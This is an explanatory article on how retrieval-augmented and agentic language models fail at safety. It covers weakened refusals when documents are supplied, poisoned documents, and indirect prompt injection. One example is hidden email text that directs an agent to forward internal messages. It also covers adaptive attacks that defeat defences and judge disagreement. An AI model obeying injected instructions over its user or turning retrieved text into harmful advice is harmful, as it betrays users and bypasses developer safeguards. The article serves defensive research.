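# Safety failures of language models that read retrieved documents and long inputs

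## What happens when a model answers from documents, and what can go wrong?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Without other sources, a model answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's input. Companies use RAG so that a chatbot can answer from their own files. People do something similar by hand when they paste a long contract or report into a chat.

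According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), RAG can give more factual answers than a model without retrieved documents, and an operator can update the system's knowledge by changing the documents instead of retraining the model. But the model reads text that may come from people unknown to its developer and user, and safety fails in new ways. The model may answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, repeat a false claim that someone planted in a document, or obey an instruction that someone hid there.

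### From question to answer

Take a company that gives its employees an assistant for questions about the staff handbook. An employee asks how many days of parental leave the company allows. Authors divide the work that follows in different ways (*Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) has three stages, the systematic review four), but it comes to roughly this:

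1. Well before anyone asks anything, software splits the handbook into passages. The handbook is the corpus, the collection that the system searches. Passages are often about a paragraph long. When An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, split English Wikipedia this way, they got 20,464,398 of them.
2. A component called the retriever scores the passages against the question. Older retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, compare words. Most newer ones turn each passage and the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe a database that stores these lists until a question arrives.
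3. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. An and colleagues used k = 5, and so did *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), in tests with OpenAI's GPT-5. For the employee's question, the top five should include the passage on parental leave.
4. Software joins an instruction, the five passages and the question into one input.
5. The model reads that input and writes the answer.

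An and colleagues put the last two steps in a formula, which in plain notation is

r = G(i + D_k + q)

where q is the query (the employee's question), D_k is the set of k retrieved documents d_1, …, d_k, and i is the instruction, for example to answer from the documents only. G is the language model and r is its response. The plus sign means joining text, not adding numbers. Without retrieval the formula shrinks to r = G(i′ + q), with a different instruction i′.

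The company wrote the instructions i, the employee wrote the question q, and the retrieved documents D_k may contain text from anyone who can get a page into the corpus. The model G receives all of this as one stretch of text. The software can label the parts, but the model still has to work out from the input what kind of trust each writer's words deserve.

Telling a model to answer only from the documents does not guarantee that it will. An and colleagues gave models this instruction with harmless questions, then supplied five random passages unrelated to the question. Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, presumably from memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept closer to the documents, answered 1.9% correctly.

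### The context window, and pasting in a whole file

The model's context is everything it reads at once, including the instructions, question, documents and any earlier conversation. The context window is the maximum length of that text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit still matters for large jobs. In *SurGE* (2025), a test of how well models write surveys of scientific literature, the basic RAG system retrieves 100 papers per topic, splits them into batches that fit the window, has a model summarise each batch, and then has a model merge the summaries.

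A staff handbook fits easily into a current model's context window, so the employee could skip the search and paste in the whole file. The input then has the same form as before, with the full handbook in place of D_k. The model still reads a lot of text written by other people alongside a short question, and much of what can go wrong with retrieved passages can go wrong here too.

A planted passage in a RAG corpus reaches the model only when the retriever ranks it among the top k for someone's question, whereas a passage in a pasted file reaches the model every time. A pasted file also contains far more irrelevant text, so researchers can test whether length alone weakens a model's safety.

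### Three failures

After a model has learned to produce text, developers give it safety training, which uses examples and feedback to teach it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as they intend. A good deal of this training uses short requests with no documents attached. An and colleagues describe current methods as designed mainly for use without retrieval, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, say most safety training uses short contexts. These are general descriptions of the field, not audits of any company's training data, but they give a reason to doubt that refusals learned in short chats will carry over to the handbook assistant.

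Suppose an employee asks the assistant how to get invented expenses past the finance department. In a plain chat, the model would probably decline. In the RAG system, the retriever finds the handbook's passages on how finance checks claims, and the model may turn them into advice on avoiding the checks. An and colleagues saw real cases of this, including one in which a model used a document about police monitoring vehicles with GPS trackers to produce advice on using GPS to evade pursuit.

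This can happen without any tampering, when the documents are genuine and the user simply makes a request. If there is an adversary, it is the user, who wants something the developer does not want the model to provide.

An attacker who can upload pages to the handbook might add one that gives the wrong number of leave days. If the retriever picks it up, the assistant can repeat the figure to an employee who had no part in the attack. Researchers call such a page a poisoned document. Ni and colleagues consider it realistic to assume an attacker who can add documents but cannot read or delete the others, and who knows little about the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that the attacker need not touch the model or the user's prompt.

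In the third failure, called indirect prompt injection, an outsider again plants text, but this text contains an instruction for the model to follow. Researchers described the attack in 2023. It is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending email or running code, and can also read private data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text directing an agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent sends the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't need a particular victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

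A poisoned document with a false figure exploits the model's intended behaviour, which is to answer from the documents. An injected instruction makes the model abandon its task or add to it, because the model follows commands in text it should only read. Different defences are therefore likely to help against each attack. Comparing sources might expose a wrong number of leave days, but it would do little against an email that contains an instruction.

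*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intentions of the model's developer, and prompt injections, in which a third party works against the intentions of the user. A plain harmful request belongs with jailbreaks, except that the user needs no trick.

These categories overlap in practice. An attacker can plant a document containing instructions, or one full of harmful material meant to draw out a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues collected 64 attack studies up to April 2026. In 42 of them, the attack begins with content planted before retrieval, whatever the attacker's goal. Their survey also covers two separate problems: attacks that extract private records from the corpus and attacks that make the system refuse legitimate questions.

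### How researchers measure safety

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would score perfectly, so evaluators also need the over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that it declines. Anthropic uses a slightly different pair of numbers: the share of harmful prompts where the model's reply did not assist the harm, and the share of legitimate prompts that it refused. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and 0% when Anthropic ran it without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model). With the instructions Anthropic uses on its own chat site, it scored 99.53% and 0.34%. These figures come from tests of single messages. They don't measure how the model behaves in longer conversations, which Anthropic tests separately, or with a handbook in its context.

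Retrieval also makes refusals harder to interpret. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Microsoft's Phi-4-14B a harmful question. With no documents, the model declined, saying the topic was dangerous. With random documents about gardening, it replied that the documents did not contain the information. Only the first reply is a refusal in the sense that matters for safety, since in the second case the model might well have answered if the search had found relevant documents.

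A harmless reply can also be mistaken for a harmful one because it isn't a refusal. When asked about intercepting network traffic, the same model warned that this was illegal and explained how to protect a network against it.

Many studies measure the share of a model's answers that are unsafe. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually use an automatic judge, often a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. An and colleagues used one guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 2. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three and counted an answer as unsafe when at least two flagged it.

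The three judges agreed only moderately. Their pairwise scores on Cohen's kappa were 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Google's ShieldGemma, which checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, flagged 0.8% of answers about financial crime, while LlamaGuard-3 flagged 17.2%. The judges still showed broadly the same trends when their results were averaged over many answers.

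Automatic judges do much worse on answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with human labels on answers from four open models (two versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B) and finds that, on average, the judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful. The sample therefore heavily over-represents cases that fool judges, so the result is not an error rate for ordinary answers. It is still a good reason to distrust small differences between studies. A large change in one model's score when documents are added, measured with the same judge, is stronger evidence, though documents also change the style of the answers, and style can affect a judge's ratings.

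Researchers usually measure attacks by their attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define this as the fraction of attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. They argue that researchers often compare rates that do not measure the same thing. For a poisoned document, success may mean that the attacker's chosen answer appears somewhere in the response, which simple text matching can detect. For an injected instruction, it may mean that the agent carried out the forbidden action.

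The chance that an attack succeeds at least once also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1% of the time would then have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some targets are easier than others, but the success rate per attempt can still be very different from the rate per target for the same system.

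Finally, it matters whether the attacker can respond to the defence. A fixed (or static) test replays known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive tests with ample computing power can support a claim of robustness, because a defence may block every known attack and still fail against a new one.

Anthropic reports results from a fixed benchmark and from a test closer to an adaptive attack. On the benchmark's 1,804 injection attacks, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The other test used an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each of those same scenarios, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall and at least once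 in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Neither test included Anthropic's additional protections against injection. The two tests used different scenarios, so the stronger attacker may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 when it is defended by spotlighting, which marks off parts of the input to help the model keep to the user's task. One automated attack method succeeded 18.0% of the time when it took no account of the defence and 82.4% when it adapted to it. A second method rose from 13.0% to 64.8%, and a third from 75.2% to 82.2%. Even the non-adaptive result therefore depended heavily on which attack the testers chose.

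## Do models answer more harmful requests when they retrieve documents, even without an attacker?

Most tested models answer more harmful requests when they retrieve documents, though the size of the effect varies widely and a few models barely change. The main evidence is a comparison that An and colleagues published in April 2025. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, both with and without retrieved documents. The documents were the five paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for each question in a Wikipedia corpus that nobody had tampered with.

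Retrieval markedly changed the share of unsafe answers for eight of the eleven models, usually increasing it. The clearest case is Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, which gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without documents and 9.2% (more than 500) with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of unsafe answers stayed low.

Someone choosing a model for the handbook assistant by its safety in plain chat would have thought Llama-3-8B was almost perfectly safe. Models' safety rankings seem to carry over to retrieval better than their scores do. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval is likely to be the safest with it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's 2026 tests of five open models partly support this, but Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

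### Most of the unsafe answers came with safe documents

Wikipedia has articles on explosives, poisons and fraud, so the obvious explanation is that the retriever found dangerous text and the model passed it on. An and colleagues checked this by sorting the retrieved sets of paragraphs into safe and unsafe ones. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, that gives three situations to compare:

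| What the model had in front of it | Share of questions | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | all | 0.3% |
| A safe set of documents | 94.7% | 7.9% |
| An unsafe set of documents | 5.3% | 31.5% |

The overall rate with retrieval is the average of the last two rows, weighted by how often each kind of set turned up:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% = 9.15%

This matches the measured 9.2% up to rounding. About 82% of the unsafe answers (7.48 / 9.15) came with safe documents.

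The model was about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer when the set of retrieved documents was unsafe as when it was safe, but unsafe sets were rare. If a filter had removed every unsafe set and the model had then behaved as it did with the safe ones, its rate of unsafe answers would have fallen from 9.2% to 7.9%, which is still about 26 times the rate without documents.

The fourfold gap between 7.9% and 31.5% is harder to interpret because An and colleagues did not assign documents to questions at random. The questions that retrieved unsafe paragraphs may have been more dangerous or more specific to begin with, which could explain some of the gap. The comparison with 0.3% is much less affected, because safe sets cover nearly all of the questions.

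### How a harmless paragraph leads to a harmful answer

An and colleagues examined unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and saw two behaviours. In one, the model repurposes a harmless fact, as when it turned the document on police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. A filter that checked such a document alone would not flag it, because the harm appears only when the model combines the document with the question.

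In the other, the paragraphs are about the right subject but lack the harmful details, and the model supplies them from what it learned in training. This fits the test with random documents, where Phi-3-Medium often used its training knowledge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely did. That may partly explain Claude's low rate, since a model that adds little knowledge of its own has fewer ways to give a harmful answer when the documents are safe.

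The number of documents mattered too: unsafe answers tended to become more common as An and colleagues supplied more of them.

### When a low score reflects weak reading

A model can also look safe because it makes poor use of documents in general. Google's Gemma appeared to have a good safety record with retrieval, so An and colleagues tested it on harmless questions with documents. It answered only 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%. Its failure to answer harmful questions is therefore weak evidence that it recognised them as harmful. A model with the same safety training that used documents better might well have given more unsafe answers.

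This makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rate and Gemma's hard to compare from unsafe answers alone.

An and colleagues also found that adversarial tests built for models without retrieval transferred poorly to models with it.

### How far to trust the numbers

All of these rates depend on one automatic judge, Llama Guard 2. It disagreed with the classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench on 15% of answers. That is more than Llama-3-8B's whole unsafe share of 9.2%, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The rise from 0.3% is more believable, even though documents change the style of the answers, which affects the judge. An and colleagues also used only one retriever, BM25, and tested no models trained specifically for RAG.

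A separate team later ran much the same comparison with a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In October 2025, *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models, using BM25 to retrieve three documents per question from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark and 313 from StrongREJECT.

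| Model | Redteaming Resistance, no documents | Redteaming Resistance, with documents | StrongREJECT, no documents | StrongREJECT, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 29.8 | 50.9 | 31.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.2 | 44.3 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 10.5 | 21.7 | 8.8 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 5.9 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |

The rate of harmful answers rose in all eight comparisons, and most of the rises are too large to be explained by noise between runs. Documents made much less difference on a third set of requests, which people had worded to get past refusals (from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 8.9). The models already gave harmful answers to between 56% and 87% of those requests without documents, so there was less room for an increase.

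Zhan and colleagues also tested a filter similar to the hypothetical one above. They took a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that could run its own searches, which they had further trained to answer factual questions accurately, and removed unsafe documents from its search results. The share of Redteaming Resistance questions it answered harmfully fell from 32.4% to 31.7%. This small reduction is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic for Llama-3-8B.

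### From Wikipedia to the open web

In both of these comparisons, software fetched the documents automatically. Many products instead use an agent that decides whether to search and what to search for. In May 2025, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues tested such agents in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), using four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. An earlier workshop version was titled *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (2025). Each model answered first without retrieval, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and then as two different agents that could search the open web, built with the software frameworks Agno and AutoGen.

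The open models could also be compared with versions that other developers had modified to remove refusals. The method removes the internal signal associated with refusing and leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged. If an agent refuses no more often than the modified version of the same model, retrieval has reduced refusals about as much as deliberate tampering would.

The next table shows the percentage of requests each model refused, out of 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark and 250 harmful tasks from the SafeArena benchmark. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is the rate after Yu and colleagues added safety prompts, which instruct the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer before giving it.

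| Requests | Model | No retrieval | Refusals stripped | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 6 | 68 → 84 | 55 → 77 | 82 → 85 |
| XSTest | LLaMA3.2-3B | 98 | 79 | 86 → 97 | 88 → 87 | 88 → 90 |
| XSTest | Gemma3-4B | 98 | 75 | 79 → 83 | 78 → 93 | 83 → 95 |
| XSTest | Mistral0.3-7B | 95 | 47 | 81 → 87 | 79 → 78 | 78 → 77 |
| XSTest | GPT-4o-mini | 96 | – | 85 → 76 | 89 → 94 | 85 → 90 |
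| SafeArena | Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 10 | 62 → 68 | 67 → 65 | 72 → 82 |
| SafeArena | LLaMA3.2-3B | 82 | 58 | 65 → 75 | 62 → 79 | 61 → 82 |
| SafeArena | Gemma3-4B | 88 | 24 | 63 → 79 | 61 → 79 | 57 → 78 |
| SafeArena | Mistral0.3-7B | 86 | 46 | 57 → 70 | 57 → 55 | 47 → 67 |
| SafeArena | GPT-4o-mini | 75 | – | 68 → 70 | 57 → 73 | 63 → 68 |

Without safety prompts, refusals fell in all 30 combinations of model, request set and agent. Some of the individual falls are within the margin of error, such as GPT-4o-mini on SafeArena with Wikipedia, but a fall in all 30 is hard to attribute to chance.

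Yu and colleagues describe safety as getting worse as access widens from no retrieval to Wikipedia to the web, but nearly all of the drop in refusals of harmful requests comes with the move to Wikipedia. Averaged over the ten rows, the refusal rate is about 90% without retrieval, 71% with Wikipedia and 70% with the web. Because Wikipedia has editors and sourcing rules, this again suggests that bad pages are not the main cause.

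In the table above, no agent refuses less often than its stripped counterpart, although the gap for Mistral on SafeArena is only one point (47% for the agent, 46% for the stripped model). In their abstract, Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that agents built on ordinary models often behave less safely than stripped models without retrieval. This claim has better support on their two other test sets, which contain questions inviting stereotypes and discrimination. On one of them, LLaMA refused 80% of the time without retrieval, 74% with its refusals stripped, and only 45% to 50% as an agent.

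Stripping also works better on some models than others. The stripped LLaMA still refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, so "as unsafe as a stripped model" can mean quite different levels of safety depending on the model.

A drop in refusals does not necessarily mean an equal rise in harm. Yu and colleagues had the automatic judge Prometheus rate each answer for safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. When the models retrieved from Wikipedia, the average over the five models dropped from 4.91 to 4.53 on XSTest and from 4.54 to 3.96 on SafeArena, though most XSTest answers stayed near the top of the scale. One of the paper's examples shows a reply that falls between a refusal and a clearly harmful answer. A model without retrieval declined a question about self-harm. With web access, it found pages on scarification as a form of body art, summarised the history of the practice and suggested consulting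 a doctor, treating a possibly desperate question as a request for a summary.

Yu and colleagues ran several further checks, most of them on LLaMA3.2-3B:

- A retriever that compares meanings instead of matching words did not help. Refusals dropped from 97% to 68% on XSTest and from 82% to 36% on SafeArena, and the last figure is well below the 54% for the stripped model. An and colleagues' results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of BM25.
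- A single retrieved document accounted for most of the decline. Allowing ten documents per search and up to four rounds of searching made things only slightly worse. An and colleagues saw a stronger effect of quantity, but in a different setup, where the documents arrived without the model having to search for them.
- On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no significant difference to the safety of the answers (4.39 without it and 4.45 with it). The agents had not become generally careless.

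In both studies, the conditions differed in more than the documents. An and colleagues had to use a different instruction when the model had documents to answer from, and Yu and colleagues gave their agents tools and search instructions. Any of these differences could weaken refusals, and separating their effects requires tests that vary one at a time.

### Do safety prompts fail?

Yu and colleagues list the finding that safety prompts fail to prevent the decline as one of their main contributions. Later in the paper, they make the milder claim that the prompts help but do not fully offset the effect of retrieval. The table supports the milder claim, though some of the gains are larger than either claim implies.

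The prompts raised the refusal rate in 24 of the 30 combinations. On average, refusals fell from 90% to 71% with retrieval and rose to 79% with the prompts, which reversed a little under half of the drop. In six combinations, the agent's refusal rate ended up within three points of the model's rate without retrieval. LLaMA with Wikipedia, for example, returned to 97% on XSTest, against 98% originally. On SafeArena, LLaMA with the AutoGen web agent recovered fully, from 61% to 82%. Yu and colleagues seem to have overlooked this case, since they state that only one agent, built on Qwen, regained its original refusal rate, on a set of stereotype questions.

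The prompts were unreliable, however, and their effect on one combination of model and setup did not predict their effect on another. Mistral gained 20 points on SafeArena with one web agent and lost two with the other. GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused less often on XSTest with the prompts (76%) than without them (85%). The error margins on those two figures overlap, so the prompts may not have reduced refusals, but they clearly did not bring the model back to its original 96%.

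The table also covers only harmful requests, so it leaves open how much over-refusal the prompts caused.

A later paper, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026), found similarly mixed results on the slightly different question of whether a model agrees to fetch a web page for a harmful request in the first place. Safety warnings in the system prompt, the tool description or both reduced how often models agreed by an average of 14.2 percentage points across six open models. With both warnings, the models still fetched the page for between 6% and 72% of harmful requests, depending on the model. Safety prompts are easy to add and probably worth using, but their effect needs testing on the operator's own system.

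### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of the models in these studies are small, and some are old. Larger models seem to be less affected. Yu and colleagues compared four versions of Gemma 3 with and without retrieval from Wikipedia. On XSTest, the smallest model, with one billion parameters, refused 99% of prompts without retrieval and 68% with it, while the largest, with 27 billion, refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by 58 points for the smallest model and by 21 points for the largest, which is still a large drop.

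Retrieval makes some commercial models' answers much more harmful than others'. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had agents fetch pages that were relevant to a harmful request but argued against it. Harmfulness, scored from 1 to 5, rose by 0.61 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 0.07 each for OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. Those two models refused almost every request without retrieval and still refused most requests with it.

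The pattern persists in 2026 models, at least when they use tools. Every model tested in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) failed to refuse harmful requests more often with tools than without, though the requests combined images and text and did not involve document retrieval. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best record without tools, failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without them and 18.1% with them. The average rose from 22.1% to 26.3% for commercial models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for open ones. These increases are much smaller than those Zhan and colleagues measured for Qwen-2.5-7B, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether newer models have become more robust to retrieval itself.

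## Is it the documents' content, their topic or the act of fetching them that weakens refusal?

Retrieved documents might weaken refusal because they contain harmful information, because they raise a subject on which the model already has harmful knowledge, or because the model has to use a tool to get them. Earlier comparisons did not separate these causes, since a search step chose the documents and the instructions changed along with them. In 2026, two groups chose the documents themselves so they could vary one factor at a time. Documents that contain the answer to a harmful request weaken refusal the most. Harmless documents on the same subject are enough to weaken refusal in some models, particularly Qwen models, and fetching a page seems to add a smaller, separate effect.

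### One set of questions, four kinds of input

In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same subject but without the answer, and with random articles on harmless subjects such as gardening. An AI model had written each question from a particular Wikipedia article. A second model checked the documents and found no answers in the on-topic articles, and a full answer in 58% of the articles meant to contain one (the other 42% contained part of it).

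Because the right answer was known, it was possible to measure how often each model gave it:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

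All five models gave correct answers to harmful questions far more often when the document contained the answer. Even Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B, the most cautious of the five, did so for about two questions in five. The same models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when the document contained the answer, so weak reading cannot explain their lower rates on harmful ones, though it may have done so for Gemma in An and colleagues' tests. Models that did better on harmless questions tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70), but with only five models this could easily be chance.

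These results also suggest another reading of An and colleagues' finding that most unsafe answers came with safe documents. A filter can classify an encyclopedia paragraph as safe even if it contains the detail needed to answer a harmful question. Some of their "safe" sets may therefore have had the same effect as the articles in this test that contained the answer.

### Correct answers and harmful answers

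The automatic judges rated fewer answers harmful than the table suggests. They did not flag some correct answers that describe historical events or nonviolent crimes, though Indira Saravanan and Fraser think many of these deserved a flag. In other cases, the model gave the information but added that it was for educational purposes only.

An answer can also be harmful without matching the reference, so counting only correct answers can miss an increase in harm. When Qwen was given on-topic articles, its share of correct answers hardly changed (15.9% to 17.3%), but the judges rated clearly more of its answers harmful than without documents.

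For all five models, judged harm was highest with the article that contained the answer. The increase was largest for questions on subjects such as explosives, drugs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, where a harmful answer needs technical detail. With articles that were only on topic, harm was roughly at or below its original level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. Phi's rate was slightly above its original level but very low, and only Qwen's rate clearly increased.

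In one example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but answered directly when given an article that contained the answer. When given on-topic articles about a type of mortar, it replied that they lacked the details but still listed some considerations, presumably from memory. With random articles, it replied only that they lacked the details.

Random articles produced the safest behaviour in every model, partly because the models were instructed to answer only from the documents. Models generally cited missing information more often with random articles than with on-topic ones. The random articles are also a weak test of whether length matters, because some were very short. In one example, the three random articles totalled 8,261 characters, compared with 33,864 for the three on-topic ones.

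All of these harm ratings depend on the three guard models, whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Those scores look worse than they are, because of how kappa treats rare labels. If p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

When both judges call most answers safe, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is high, so a few disagreements lower kappa a lot. In an extreme case from *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing model safety, two automatic judges agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 answers, but their kappa was only 0.65.

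In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's data, LlamaGuard-3 flagged 14.1% of answers and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 19.6%. They would agree by chance on 0.141 × 0.196 + 0.859 × 0.804, or about 72% of answers. Their kappa of 0.66 implies that they agreed on about 90%. The same calculation gives about 85% for each of the other two pairs of judges. Most of the disagreement must concern answers that at least one judge flagged, which are the ones that matter, so a small difference between two conditions is weak evidence. This casts doubt on Phi's slight rise with on-topic articles, but not on the large increase when the document contained the answer.

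### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal and colleagues published the other study in May 2026. They collected 1,405 real web pages for 320 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each page from 1 to 5 for relevance and stance. Relevance is how closely the page matches the subject of the request, and the collection includes only pages rated 3 or higher on it. Stance ranges from opposing the behaviour, for example with warnings or counterarguments, to providing what was requested. Human annotators rated 300 of the pages and agreed with GPT-4 fairly well.

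Eight open models then had to fetch a page with a tool and answer the request. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The next table shows average scores. Its last column combines off-topic pages of all stance levels.

| Model | No page | Opposing page | Enabling page | Off-topic page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | 3.62 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 | 2.19 |
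| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | 3.27 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.81 | 1.36 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 3.03 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 1.72 |

Enabling pages raised harm the most, but pages arguing against the behaviour also raised it, from 1.80 to 2.25, about 40% of the increase that enabling pages caused. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. Pages one step up the stance scale, which discuss the subject without providing what the user wants, averaged 2.73, not far below the enabling pages. For these models, a relevant page can therefore cause most of the increase in harm without containing the harmful material.

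The off-topic pages covered malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, and some gave detailed instructions. When the request was about something else, harm was 1.72 with these pages and 1.80 in a replication, compared with 1.80 without a page. Dangerous text in the context therefore seems to weaken refusal only when it matches the request.

The opposing pages raised harm reliably in five of the eight models: the three smaller Qwen models, Granite and Phi-4-mini. The size of the increase is less certain than it appears from the table. Nawal and colleagues also report a 95% confidence interval for each model's increase, and for all four Qwen models the increase in the table lies above the interval. The midpoints of the eight intervals average about 0.26, while the increases in the table average 0.45. The intervals and the table may have been calculated from different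 sets of requests. The opposing pages differed from the others in length, source and vocabulary as well as stance, because no single web page can both oppose and enable the same behaviour.

### Where the harmful details come from

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B to add a false accusation of genocide to an encyclopedia article. Without a retrieved page, the model refused and responded that credible sources did not support the claim. After it fetched a fact-checking article that debunked the accusation, it wrote the false passage, with citation numbers that do not appear in the fact-check.

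Nawal and colleagues think the page activates related knowledge the model already has. They took 100 requests for each of two Qwen models and examined the cases where an opposing page had raised the harm score. Those pages scored about 2 on the harm scale, while the models' answers scored above 4. About nine in ten three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the page, but this is weak evidence alone because a paraphrase would also consist mostly of new sequences. A better test compared each answer with what the same model wrote about the request without a page and with its refusals removed. The answer shared more vocabulary with that text than with the page in 79% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 91% for the 14-billion one. These percentages come from only 14 and 11 cases.

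In a further experiment, Nawal and colleagues estimated the probability that a reply would open with words typical of a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.83 without a page and 0.18 with an opposing page. It rose back to 0.65 when they replaced the page's words about the harmful subject with neutral ones but kept its warnings, and it was 0.77 with an unrelated page of the same length. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with probabilities of 0.92, 0.30, 0.81 and 0.79 in the same order.

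This supports the idea that the subject matters more than the warnings, though the recovery probably looks larger than it is. The experiment used requests on which the opposing page had already done harm, so almost any other page would look better. The off-topic results in the table don't have this problem, because they cover all requests and all eight models.

### Pasted text and fetched text

In the tests above, the model fetched the page itself. To find out whether this matters, Nawal and colleagues also placed the text of the same pages directly in the input. Averaged over all levels of stance, the harm scores were:

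| How the page reached the model | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Text placed in the input | 2.47 |
| Fetched by the model after it received the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Fetched by the model before it received the harmful request | 2.44 |

Reading the page accounts for 0.67 points of the 0.86-point increase, and fetching it adds the other 0.19. The figure for pasted text is the relevant one for the handbook assistant, because software finds the passages and the model only reads them.

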